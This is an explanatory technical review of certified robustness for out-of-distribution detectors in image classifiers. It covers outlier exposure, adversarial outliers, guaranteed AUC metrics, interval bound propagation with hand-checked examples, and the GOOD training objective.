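# Certified robustness of out-of-distribution detectors within perturbation balls

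## What a certified outlier detector promises and how it is scored

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes learned from labelled examples. A classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour photographs, has ten labels, including dog and truck, and returns one of them even for a photograph of a chimpanzee. The usual safeguard is an out-of-distribution detector, which scores every input, accepts high-scoring inputs as in-distribution (the kind of data the classifier learned to label) and rejects low-scoring ones as outliers. A person can then look at the rejected input, or the system can fall back on a cautious default.

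Standard out-of-distribution detectors do well on many naturally occurring outliers but very badly on deliberately altered ones, because a change too small to notice can raise an outlier's score enough for the detector to accept it. Certified detection attempts to rule this out by proving an upper bound on the score a given outlier can reach under any change up to a fixed size.

### Confidence as a detection score

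Most of the certified work uses the classifier's own confidence as the detection score. For an input x and K classes, the network computes K raw numbers, the logits fₖ(x), and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

The confidence is the largest of these probabilities. With ten classes it cannot fall below 10%, its value when the network gives every class the same probability. It rises quickly with the largest logit. If nine logits are 0 and the tenth is 3, the confidence is 69%, and if the tenth is 6, it is 98%. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) reviews several other scores that use the logits or the network's inner features. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021)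 uses confidence because it is easy to interpret and because earlier work had found it no worse at detecting outliers.

A detector also needs a threshold τ. It accepts an input x if the score h(x) ≥ τ and rejects x otherwise. Practitioners usually choose τ so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, because they have in-distribution data but cannot know which outliers the detector will encounter.

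Nothing in ordinary training pushes the confidence down on chimpanzees. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, supplied the missing pressure with the technique in their title, outlier exposure (OE). They train on two collections at once, the labelled in-distribution images and a large set of unrelated images, the training out-distribution. The quantity they minimise is

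(average of −log p_y(x) over labelled images x with label y) + λ · (average of −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(z) over training outliers z)

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is smallest when the network assigns probability 1/K to each of the K classes, so training pushes the confidence on outliers towards that minimum. The weight λ balances the two terms, and Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images. For the CIFAR classifiers, they took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset scraped from the web, after removing the CIFAR images from it.

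OE is useful largely because it also works on kinds of outlier that were not in the training collection. A classifier of house numbers, exposed to natural photographs in training, could afterwards pick out emojis. On test outliers from datasets not used in training, OE raised the AUC, a measure of separation defined below, from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100, a sister dataset with a hundred other classes.

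### The chimpanzee

A classifier that has low confidence on an outlier can still become overconfident under attack. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) show this in the first figure of *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, the paper that introduced certified training for this task. They give a CIFAR-100 picture of a chimpanzee to several CIFAR-10 classifiers. The ordinarily trained one is overconfident, while the one trained with OE has low confidence, as it should. They then search for the image on which the OE classifier is most confident, among all images that differ from the original by at most 0.01 in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and is barely visible. The OE classifier is overconfident on the image they find.

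The chimpanzee example is typical. In *ATOM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) tested an OE detector for CIFAR-10 on outliers from six datasets. The detector accepted 3.66% of the outliers before the attack and 99.94% after it.

Two methods address this by attacking outliers during training. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proposed Adversarial Confidence Enhanced Training (ACET), which searches the neighbourhood of each training outlier for a point of high confidence and lowers the confidence there. ATOM, by Chen and colleagues, adds an "outlier" class to the classifier, selects training outliers on which the current model is uncertain, and trains on a mixture of attacked and unaltered ones.

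Both methods can help, but the evidence for them is that past attacks failed. A better attack may succeed, as happened with ATOM. Chen and colleagues reported that it had an AUC of 88% under attack on CIFAR-100. Meinke and colleagues later attacked the published model, allowing smaller changes than it was trained to withstand, and reduced its AUC to between 0.2% and 15% on four sets of outliers.

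ACET and GOOD₈₀ both withstand the attack on the chimpanzee picture. GOOD₈₀ is one of the networks that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained (GOOD stands for Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection, and the 80 is a training setting). For GOOD₈₀, they also have a proof that its confidence in any class stays below 22.7% everywhere within 0.01 of the picture, so nobody needs to search that region any further.

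### The promise

The proof concerns a perturbation ball, B(x, ε), which is the set of all valid images within distance ε of x. "Valid" means that the pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Two distances are in use:

- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. An ℓ∞ ball lets every value move by ε at the same time.
- The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 ball is a budget, and an attacker can spend it on a few pixels or spread it thinly over all of them.

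A certificate for x is a number u(x) such that

h(x′) ≤ u(x) for every x′ in B(x, ε).

If u(x), an upper bound on the detector's score within the ball, lies below the threshold τ, the detector provably rejects x and every variant of it in the ball. The two main ways to obtain u(x) are to carry lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer and to average the score over random noise. Both usually give a value somewhat higher than the true maximum, which makes the bound loose but still valid.

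Certificates for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls are hard to compare. A CIFAR image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Changing each value by 0.01 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 0.01 × √3072 ≈ 0.55, so an ℓ2 ball needs a radius of about 0.55 to contain an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.01. That ℓ2 ball also contains many images outside the ℓ∞ ball. Converting between distances can therefore make a guarantee useless. An earlier method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), states its confidence ceilings in a stretched Euclidean distance fitted to the training data. When Bitterwolf and colleagues converted these ceilings to ℓ∞ terms, they exceeded the highest confidence on any in-distribution test image, even around images of pure noise.

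A certificate holds only for x and its ball. The figure of 22.7% therefore applies to one photograph, and a photograph of another chimpanzee needs its own certificate, which may be worse. A certificate also doesn't make the score of x low. Since x lies in its own ball, u(x) can never be less than h(x). If the classifier confidently mistakes the chimpanzee for a dog, a certificate can only give the true but useless guarantee that the score stays under 97% or so.

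A certificate applies to the original outlier, but the operator of a deployed system sees only x′, the altered picture, and so cannot look up the certificate that covers it. Researchers compute certificates on test sets of known outliers. Anyone who relies on these results in deployment assumes that future outliers will resemble the ones in the test set.

Two other kinds of result are also called guarantees, but neither implies this one. The first kind concerns inputs infinitely far from the data. Hein and colleagues proved that the confidence of a typical ReLU network (linear layers with negative values set to zero in between) approaches 100% as almost any input is scaled up without limit. Meinke and colleagues built a detector whose confidence provably falls to 1/K instead. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, however, so images never get that far from the data. The second kind is statistical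 and limits how often a detector raises a false alarm on in-distribution data. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), such a limit still holds during an attack in which the share of outliers the detector catches drops from 61.5% to 0.4%.

### Why only the outliers move

An attacker can raise an outlier's score until the detector accepts it, or lower an in-distribution input's score until the detector rejects it. Stoica and colleagues define both attacks and designed their detector to resist them, though without certificates. The certificates described above cover only the first attack.

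Meinke and colleagues give two reasons for the restriction. First, an outlier is by definition far in meaning from every class, so no invisible change should move a chimpanzee into the region of dogs. The right answer is less clear for a perturbed photograph of a dog. If the change looks like camera noise, the result is still an ordinary photograph of a dog. If it is a pattern that no camera would produce, the input is atypical, and rejecting it is arguably correct. Second, robustness around in-distribution inputs tends to reduce accuracy, which discourages people from using it, and Meinke and colleagues wanted a method that does not affect the classifier's performance.

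This seems right but incomplete, because an attacker who only wants to jam a system can still push good inputs below the threshold. How much that matters depends on the consequences of a rejection. A needless second look by a doctor does less harm than a confident wrong diagnosis, but letting a stranger halt a car on the motorway could be dangerous. Certificates for altered in-distribution inputs do exist. The detector in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) provably rejects every adversarial example within an ℓ2 budget, but in exchange it also rejects some clean inputs. The paper defines an adversarial example as an input altered to mislead the classifier, so its certificate protects the label but does not solve the problem of the chimpanzee.

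### From single images to a test set

A certificate concerns one image. To compare detectors, researchers need a number for a whole test set, and the usual one is the AUC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simpler reading than its name suggests. It is the probability that a random in-distribution input x scores higher than a random outlier z:

AUC = P[ h(x) > h(z) ]

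A value of 1 (or 100%) means perfect separation. A score that carries no information gets 0.5. No threshold enters into it.

The worst-case AUC leaves the in-distribution inputs where they are and moves every outlier to the highest-scoring point of its ball:

worst-case AUC = P[ h(x) > max h(z′) ], with the maximum over all z′ in B(z, ε)

Each outlier moves within its own ball. Meinke and colleagues mention a harsher variant that uses only the worst outlier in the whole set, but they don't use it because one confidently misjudged image would bring the score close to zero.

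For the networks in question an exact computation of that maximum is out of reach, so the papers close in on it from two sides. An attack finds some point in the ball with a high score, and the true maximum is at least as high. The AUC with attacked scores for the outliers is the adversarial AUC (AAUC). A certificate gives a ceiling, and the true maximum is at most as high. The AUC with ceilings in place of the outliers' scores is the guaranteed AUC (GAUC). Higher outlier scores mean fewer in-distribution inputs above them, and therefore

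GAUC ≤ worst-case AUC ≤ AAUC.

The clean AUC is at least as high as the AUC under attack, provided the attack keeps the original image whenever it finds nothing better. This ordering is certain to hold only if the AUCs are computed on the same images. To save computation, Bitterwolf and colleagues ran their attacks on at most 1,000 outliers per dataset, but they computed their certificates on the full test sets, so very small differences between the two columns of their results may be sampling noise.

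The AUC averages over all possible thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. The false positive rate at 95% (FPR) is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Meinke and colleagues also compute an adversarial version from attacked scores (AFPR) and a guaranteed version from certified upper bounds on the scores (GFPR). Lower values are better, so the order is the reverse of the one for AUC: FPR ≤ AFPR ≤ worst-case FPR ≤ GFPR.

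The literature has two opposite conventions for the false positive rate. Hendrycks and colleagues count outliers as the positive class, so their false positive rate is the share of in-distribution inputs flagged as outliers when the detector catches 95% of outliers. This rate is not comparable with the figures of Meinke and colleagues, which measure a different quantity. The AUC is the same under both conventions.

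### A worked example

In a small example, four in-distribution inputs have scores 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and there are two outliers, A and B, giving eight pairs of one in-distribution input and one outlier. A threshold that accepts at least 95% of the four in-distribution inputs has to accept them all, so τ is 0.60.

| Outlier scores | A | B | Pairs in the right order | AUC | Outliers accepted |
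|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.15 | 0.30 | 8 of 8 | AUC 1.00 | FPR 0% |
| After an attack | 0.40 | 0.92 | 6 of 8 | AAUC 0.75 | AFPR 50% |
| Certified ceilings | 0.55 | 0.97 | 5 of 8 | GAUC 0.625 | GFPR 50% |

Before the attack, all four in-distribution inputs score above both outliers. After the attack, A scores 0.40, still below all four. B rises to 0.92, above the inputs at 0.90 and 0.60, so two pairs are ranked incorrectly. At its upper bound of 0.97, B would also score above the input at 0.95, and a third pair would be ranked incorrectly.

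So the worst-case AUC lies between 0.625 and 0.75. In an example this small, it must be one of those two values. It is 0.625 if some image in the ball of B reaches 0.95, and 0.75 otherwise. The attack did not find such an image, but the certificate does not rule one out. Settling the question would take a stronger attack or a tighter bound.

The worst-case false positive rate, by contrast, is exactly 50%. The ceiling for A is below the threshold, so the detector provably rejects every variant of A, while the attack on B produced an image that the detector accepts.

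The FPR can also be much harsher than the AUC. If the ceiling for A were 0.65 instead of 0.55, the GAUC would lose one pair and fall to 0.50, while the GFPR would jump to 100%. At the usual threshold, a ceiling lowers the GFPR only if it is below the confidence of 95% of in-distribution inputs. The AUC gives partial credit for a ceiling that is below the confidence of most of them.

### Values of zero and values below one half

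A detector without usable bounds gets a GAUC of exactly 0. For an ordinary network, the upper bounds that these papers compute are no tighter than the trivial bound of 1, which no probability can exceed. If u(z) = 1 for every outlier, no in-distribution score lies above it, so no pair counts. A GAUC of 0 therefore means that robustness has not been proven, though the detector may still be robust. With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, as outliers, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured an AAUC of 88.0% and a GAUC of 0.0% for ACET, so its true worst-case AUC could be anywhere between those values.

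These scores depend on how ties are counted. Standard software counts a tie as half a win, so a classifier whose confidence rounds to 100% on most in-distribution images would get a positive GAUC even with outlier confidence ceilings of 100%, which guarantee nothing. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore define a conservative AUC that gives no credit for ties, and they report that the two versions agree for every network in their paper.

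A detector with a worst-case AUC below 50% can still be better than random scoring, because the 50% baseline assumes that both groups are treated equally, whereas here the attacker can change only the outliers. Suppose the scores were pure noise and each ball held n images with independent scores, from which the attacker picks the highest. An in-distribution input would score above the outlier only if it had the highest of n + 1 random scores, which has probability 1/(n + 1). This is 50% for n = 1, 10% for n = 9, and almost zero for the number of images in a real ball. By comparison, a guaranteed AUC of 45% is a substantial result, since the in-distribution input scores higher in at least 45% of all pairs, however the attacker changes the outlier within its ball.

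Reversing the scores would improve a detector that really was worse than chance, but it would make this one accept unaltered outliers. A detector that gives every image the same score is useless, but an attack cannot raise its scores. If ties get half credit, its worst-case AUC is 50%, which is higher than that of some detectors that do separate the two groups. Under the conservative definition, which gives ties no credit, its worst-case AUC is 0.

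## Bounding the detection score with interval arithmetic

Certifying an outlier x requires an upper bound on the detection score over the entire ball B(x, ε). The ball contains too many images to check individually, so interval bound propagation (IBP) covers them all at once by replacing each value in the network's computation with a lower and an upper bound. It starts with bounds on the pixels and uses them to derive bounds on the neurons, layer by layer, up to the logits.

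Ramon Moore's *Interval Analysis* described interval arithmetic in 1966. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues used it in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) to train large image classifiers whose predicted labels provably stay the same under small changes to the input. Bitterwolf and colleagues then used it to bound a classifier's confidence on outliers.

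### The rule

For an ℓ∞ ball, the limits on the pixels are

lo₀ = max(x − ε, 0) and hi₀ = min(x + ε, 1).

Clipping each pixel's interval at 0 and 1 is allowed because the ball contains only valid images. Clipping makes some intervals narrower. For example, a black pixel can only get brighter, so its interval is half as wide as it would be without clipping. Meinke and colleagues start from the unclipped limits, which gives a bound that is still valid but sometimes looser.

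Each layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W, adds a vector b and applies an activation function σ, such as ReLU. Let W₊ be the matrix W with its negative entries set to zero, and W₋ the matrix W with its positive entries set to zero. The limits after layer m are

hiₘ = σ( W₊ hiₘ₋₁ + W₋ loₘ₋₁ + b )

loₘ = σ( W₊ loₘ₋₁ + W₋ hiₘ₋₁ + b )

Interval arithmetic handles positive and negative weights separately because a negative weight reverses the direction of an input's effect. If a neuron has weight 2 on one input and −3 on another, its value is largest when the first input is at its upper limit and the second is at its lower limit.

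The proof that these limits are sound goes layer by layer. Suppose that loₘ₋₁ ≤ z ≤ hiₘ₋₁ holds in every component for the values z that any image in the ball produces at layer m − 1. This is true of the pixels by definition. Since W₊ has no negative entries, W₊z ≤ W₊hiₘ₋₁. Since W₋ has no positive entries, W₋z ≤ W₋loₘ₋₁. Adding the two gives

Wz + b ≤ W₊hiₘ₋₁ + W₋loₘ₋₁ + b,

and an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, sigmoid or tanh, preserves the inequality. The lower limit follows in the same way. The limits therefore hold at every layer. A convolution is also a multiplication by a matrix, so the argument covers convolutional networks too.

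Gowal and colleagues compute the same limits from midpoints and radii. If μ is the midpoint of the interval and r is half its width, a linear layer turns μ into Wμ + b and r into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The midpoint passes through the layer as an ordinary image would, and the whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

Interval arithmetic suits ℓ∞ balls because an ℓ∞ ball is a box, with one interval per pixel. Applying it to an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.55 would require enclosing the ball in a box where every pixel can change by 0.55 at once, and that box would contain almost any image.

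### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and two classes:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- f₁ = 2h₁ + h₂ + 2h₃
- f₂ = h₂

The outlier is the point (0.5, 0.5), where both logits are 0.5 and the confidence is 50%, the lowest possible with two classes. With ε = 0.1, each input can lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The table compares the bounds IBP computes with the values the network can actually take in the ball.

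| Quantity | At the outlier | IBP limits | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| h₁ | 0 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| h₂ | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| h₃ | 0 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| f₁ | 0.5 | 0.3 to 1.5 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| f₂ | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 |

The limits on the hidden neurons are exact, and yet the upper limit on f₁ is 0.6 too high.

### From limits on neurons to a ceiling on confidence

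Confidence depends only on the differences between logits. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(fₖ) gives

pₖ(x′) = 1 / Σⱼ exp( −( fₖ(x′) − fⱼ(x′) ) ).

The probability of class k rises when any of the differences fₖ − fⱼ rises. If Dₖⱼ is an upper bound on the difference fₖ − fⱼ over the whole ball, with Dₖₖ = 0, then

confidence(x′) ≤ maxₖ 1 / Σⱼ exp(−Dₖⱼ) for every x′ in the ball.

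This is the certificate u(x) that Bitterwolf and colleagues use, although they write it in logarithms.

The simplest choice for Dₖⱼ is the upper limit of fₖ minus the lower limit of fⱼ. In the small network this gives 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 for the difference f₁ − f₂, and a ceiling of 1/(1 + e^(−1.2)) ≈ 0.77. But f₁ can equal 1.5 only if h₂ is 0.7, and f₂ can equal 0.3 only if h₂ is 0.3, so no input can produce both values.

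A better bound subtracts the two logits before inserting any limits. The last layer is linear, so the difference between two logits is again a linear function of the last hidden layer, with the difference of the two weight rows as its weights. Writing wₖ for the weights of class k, and lo and hi for the limits on the last hidden layer,

Dₖⱼ = (wₖ − wⱼ)₊ · hi + (wₖ − wⱼ)₋ · lo + bₖ − bⱼ.

In the small network, h₂ cancels, leaving f₁ − f₂ = 2h₁ + 2h₃. This difference has an upper bound of 0.8, which lowers the ceiling to 0.69. Gowal and colleagues had used the same merging step for certified classification and found that it improved verified accuracy slightly but consistently.

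The true maximum is even lower. Because 2h₁ + 2h₃ = 2|x₁ − x₂|, the difference is at most 0.4. It reaches 0.4 at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), where the confidence is 0.60.

| Method | Bound on f₁ − f₂ | Ceiling on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on each logit separately | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| Limits on the merged difference | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| True maximum | 0.4 | 0.60 |

With more than two classes, the bound is also loose because the sum in the denominator combines the bounds on all differences, although fₖ − fⱼ and fₖ − fᵢ may reach their maxima at different images. Taking the largest value over k does not loosen the bound further, because the highest confidence in the ball has to belong to some class.

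The exponential makes the ceiling very sensitive to the size of the bounds. With ten classes and the same bound D on all nine differences, the ceiling is 1/(1 + 9e^(−D)). It is 23% for D = 1, close to the 22.7% that GOOD₈₀ guarantees for the chimpanzee. It rises to 94% for D = 5 and 99.96% for D = 10, so even moderately loose bounds can cause a network to lose its guarantee.

### Where the looseness comes from

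In the small network, h₁ and h₃ cannot both be positive, because one requires x₁ > x₂ and the other x₂ > x₁. IBP keeps a separate interval for each neuron and does not track how the neurons depend on each other, so it sets both to 0.2 at once. This raises the bound on the difference from 0.4 to 0.8.

This can happen even without activation functions. For example, the linear neurons a = x₁ + x₂ and c = x₁ − x₂ sum to 2x₁, which can move by 2ε in either direction. IBP gives a and c a radius of 2ε each and their sum a radius of 4ε, because it adds the two radii without accounting for the cancellation of x₂.

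Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) turn this observation into a measure in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. For two linear layers W₁ and W₂, the smallest box that contains all outputs has radius |W₂W₁|ε, whereas IBP computes |W₂||W₁|ε. Multiplying the matrices before taking absolute values lets terms of opposite sign cancel, but IBP takes absolute values first, which prevents this. They call the ratio of the first radius to the second the tightness. It is 1 when IBP is exact and approaches 0 as the bounds become useless. The sum of a and c has a tightness of one half.

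They then calculate the tightness of networks with random weights, as before training. Each output sums the contributions of many paths through the hidden layer. With random signs, a sum of d such terms grows like √d, but the sum of their absolute values grows like d, so the tightness falls like 1/√d as the layer widens. For a hidden layer of 500 neurons, the tightness is about 0.056, which means the IBP interval is about 18 times too wide.

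Depth loosens the intervals more than width does, because these factors multiply. For a linear network of L layers whose hidden layers have at least d neurons each, Mao and colleagues show that the tightness is at most the two-layer value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. With six layers and 500 neurons per hidden layer, the intervals are at least 5,000 times too wide. These results are for networks without activation functions, but in their measurements on convolutional ReLU networks, tightness also falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

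Smaller initial weights shrink the true range and the IBP interval by the same factor, so the ratio between them does not change. They also make the bound itself smaller, which matters for an upper limit on confidence. A certificate can therefore improve either because the logits move less or because IBP overestimates their movement by less.

### Why training on the bounds tightens them

The limits lo and hi are functions of the weights, built from multiplications, additions and ReLUs, so gradient descent can minimise a bound like any other training loss. This training discourages weights whose effects cancel, because each such pair widens the IBP bounds and so raises the loss.

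Gowal and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 100 neurons on thirteen points. At the start, the IBP box around the outputs was far larger than the region the outputs filled, but it tightened around that region during training. They had to begin with ε = 0 and raise it slowly to its final value, because training becomes unstable without that schedule. Bitterwolf and colleagues had the same difficulty with outliers.

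For larger networks, Gowal and colleagues compared IBP with a solver that searches for the exact answer, allowing it ten minutes per image before falling back on a looser method. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, IBP could not rule out a misclassification for 68.44% of test images, compared with 67.96% for the solver, so IBP did almost as well with much less computation. The gap was wider at ε = 2/255, where the figures were 55.88% and 49.98%.

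The difference between the two radii fits what Mao and colleagues later measured. In their experiments, tightness depends mostly on the size of the box propagated through the network during training, and larger boxes lead to tighter bounds. They trained a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 in several ways. The table gives the results for training on attacked images, IBP training, and SABR, which propagates only a small box inside the ball, placed where an attack found a high loss. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a stronger verifier proved that the network gives the right label throughout the ball.

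| Training | ε | Accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | not reported |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| Attacked images | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | not reported |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

Training on attacked images leaves the bounds hundreds of times too wide at the smaller radius, whether or not it makes the detector more robust. This probably explains why ACET, in the previous section, withstood attacks well but had a guaranteed AUC of zero. Its training did not discourage the cancellations that IBP cannot account for.

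Mao and colleagues also prove a theorem on why IBP training raises the tightness. For linear networks under some technical conditions, a small step that reduces the extra loss caused by the perturbation never lowers the tightness, to first order. The conditions are restrictive, so the measurements are better evidence for real networks.

Increasing tightness lowers accuracy, as the table shows, and the algebra suggests why. Two linear layers have exact IBP bounds only if, for each input-output pair, all paths through the hidden layer have effects of the same sign. When every weight is nonzero, this condition leaves only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the combined d × d matrix free, or 19 out of 100 for d = 10. But a certificate does not need exact bounds. At 2/255, SABR certifies more images than IBP despite its much lower tightness, because it leaves the network freer to fit the data.

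These accuracy losses come from certifying the classification of in-distribution images. A detector that needs upper bounds only around outliers does not have to keep its logits stable around in-distribution images, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found that it loses much less accuracy.

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that tighter bounds usually don't make training better. They trained the same network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with several bounding methods and certified it each time with the method used in training. IBP reached a certified accuracy of 86.8%, while CROWN, which tracks linear relations between neurons and gives far tighter bounds on an ordinary network, reached 70.2%.

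They also proved that, with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter method could never do worse, so the problem must be in the optimisation. IBP bounds change continuously with the weights, whereas some tighter bounds jump. In one of their examples, a lower bound falls towards −2 as a weight approaches 1, then jumps to 0. The gradient before the jump does not reflect it, so gradient descent cannot account for it. Other tighter bounds are continuous but depend on the weights through complicated ratios of polynomials, which give gradient descent many places to get stuck, whereas IBP bounds are piecewise linear in the first layer's weights.

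This account is plausible, but the methods differ in several respects at once, so the experiments cannot show how much each property contributes. Tightness still has some effect. When Jovanović and colleagues widened the IBP intervals before each ReLU, certified accuracy fell, and with enough widening it dropped from about 85% to 13%.

### What intervals can and cannot express

Even if training can adapt a network to IBP, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that for many functions no ReLU network has exact IBP bounds. Whenever a ReLU network gives the same output at two different inputs, there is a box strictly between them whose IBP bounds include that output.

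In the small network, for example, the difference between the logits is 2|x₁ − 0.5| when x₂ is fixed at 0.5. It equals 0.2 at x₁ = 0.4 and x₁ = 0.6, and is smaller in between. The IBP bound on the difference already reaches 0.2 when x₁ ranges from 0.45 to 0.55, an interval half as wide. According to the theorem, no other ReLU network that computes this difference can eliminate the error.

From this, Mirman and colleagues derive an impossibility result for only three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, where the middle point has one label and the outer two have the other. If a network classifies them correctly with the largest possible margins, its label changes exactly at −1 and 1, where its output is 0. By the theorem, the IBP bounds then include 0 for some box strictly inside the interval from −1 to 1, so IBP cannot certify the classification on that box even though it is correct.

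Outlier detection often has this shape, because an outlier that lies between two groups of in-distribution images needs a low score, with higher scores on either side. However, the theorem requires certificates for every radius up to the point where neighbouring balls touch, and practical balls are much smaller. Two unrelated photographs differ by much more than 0.02 in at least some pixels, so balls of radius 0.01 around them are far from touching. Mirman and colleagues take their result to explain why certified accuracy is so far below ordinary accuracy, but that seems too strong for balls this small.

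Their second theorem allows gaps between the balls but applies only to networks with one hidden layer. If points with alternating labels are spaced two units apart on a line, no such network has IBP certificates of radius α around ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of them. For α = 0.5, neighbouring balls are one unit apart, and no such network has certificates around nine or more points.

Adding layers can make the small network's error arbitrarily small, though never zero on all boxes. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that for any continuous function on a bounded region, there is a ReLU network whose IBP bounds are arbitrarily close to the function's true range on every box. So if a robust detector exists, there is also a network that approximates it and that IBP can certify, except perhaps where the detector passes by only a small margin.

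That network is hard to construct. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extend the theorem to most other activation functions, but known constructions grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and a CIFAR image has 3,072. Wang and colleagues also show that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient construction exists, even when the task is only to convert a network that is already robust into one that IBP can certify.

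Tighter bounding methods reduce these limitations but don't remove them. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller et al., 2023) shows that IBP can be exact for monotonic functions of one variable, and that tighter methods can also be exact for convex ones such as |x|. With two variables, no ReLU network computes even max(x, y) in a form that methods bounding each neuron separately can bound exactly on every box, although the function's maximum on a box is just the larger of the two upper limits.

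## Training a classifier on its own certified bound (GOOD)

GOOD (Bitterwolf et al., NeurIPS 2020) trains a classifier to lower its own interval bounds around outliers. It keeps the structure of outlier exposure but computes the outlier loss from an upper bound that holds across the outlier's whole perturbation ball, rather than from the network's output on the outlier itself.

### A bound that gradient descent can use

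The natural outlier loss would be the logarithm of the confidence ceiling, maxₖ 1 / Σⱼ exp(−Dₖⱼ), where Dₖⱼ is the upper bound on the difference between logits k and j. Bitterwolf and colleagues could not train on it because the bounds Dₖⱼ are very large at the start of training. With ten classes and the same bound D = 100 on all nine differences, the ceiling is about 3 × 10⁻⁴³ below 1. Halving D to 50 would be real progress, but the ceiling would still be only about 2 × 10⁻²¹ below 1. The gradient is therefore practically zero, and gradient descent barely changes the weights.

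They therefore train on a looser bound. The sum in the denominator has K terms, and replacing each of them with the smallest one can only lower the sum and raise the ceiling. If a is the largest of all the bounds Dₖⱼ, the smallest term is e^(−a), and

log confidence(x′) ≤ a − log K for every x′ in the ball.

The constant log K does not affect training, which leaves a, the largest gap between any two logits that the interval bounds allow anywhere in the ball. This gap cannot be negative, because Dₖₖ = 0. It is zero only if the bounds prove that all logits are equal throughout the ball, which means a confidence of 1/K. The original ceiling is also lowest in this case, so both bounds have the same ideal solution.

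The looser bound can be useless as an estimate of the confidence because it can exceed 1. In the small network with logits f₁ = 2h₁ + h₂ + 2h₃ and f₂ = h₂, the bound on the difference around the outlier (0.5, 0.5) was 0.8. The original ceiling is therefore 0.69, but the looser bound is e^0.8/2 ≈ 1.11. Bitterwolf and colleagues write that the two bounds are often quite close. With ten classes this can be true only while a is small, because the original ceiling never exceeds 1 and e^a/10 passes 1 at a ≈ 2.3. The looseness does not affect the reported guarantees, since only the training loss uses the looser bound.

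### The loss

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, a can be several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss, which makes it hard to minimise directly. The GOOD loss for an outlier is therefore

L(x; ε) = log( a²/2 + 1 ).

When a is large, this is close to 2 log a − log 2, so halving a lowers the loss by about 1.4, whether a falls from 10,000 to 5,000 or from 100 to 50. When a is small, the loss is close to a²/2 and its slope is proportional to a, so training pushes a bound of 0.5 down more strongly than a bound of 0.1.

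The table compares how much each candidate loss changes when a changes slightly, for ten classes with the same bound on all nine differences.

| Largest bound a | Slope of the log ceiling | Slope of a − log K | GOOD loss | Slope of the GOOD loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 1 | 3.9 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻⁴³ | 1 | 8.5 | 0.02 |

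The small network, with a = 0.8, has a GOOD loss of log(1.32) ≈ 0.28.

A conference reviewer of the paper by Bitterwolf and colleagues found this formula somewhat ad hoc and asked why it used a square rather than a higher power. The formula does not follow from any principle, and other functions with the same two regimes might work as well. But training was less stable without the logarithm, the square or both.

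### Balancing the two losses

The full objective adds the outlier loss to the ordinary classification loss:

(average of −log p_y(x) over labelled images x with label y) + κ · (average of L(z; ε) over training outliers z)

The weight κ plays the same role as λ in outlier exposure.

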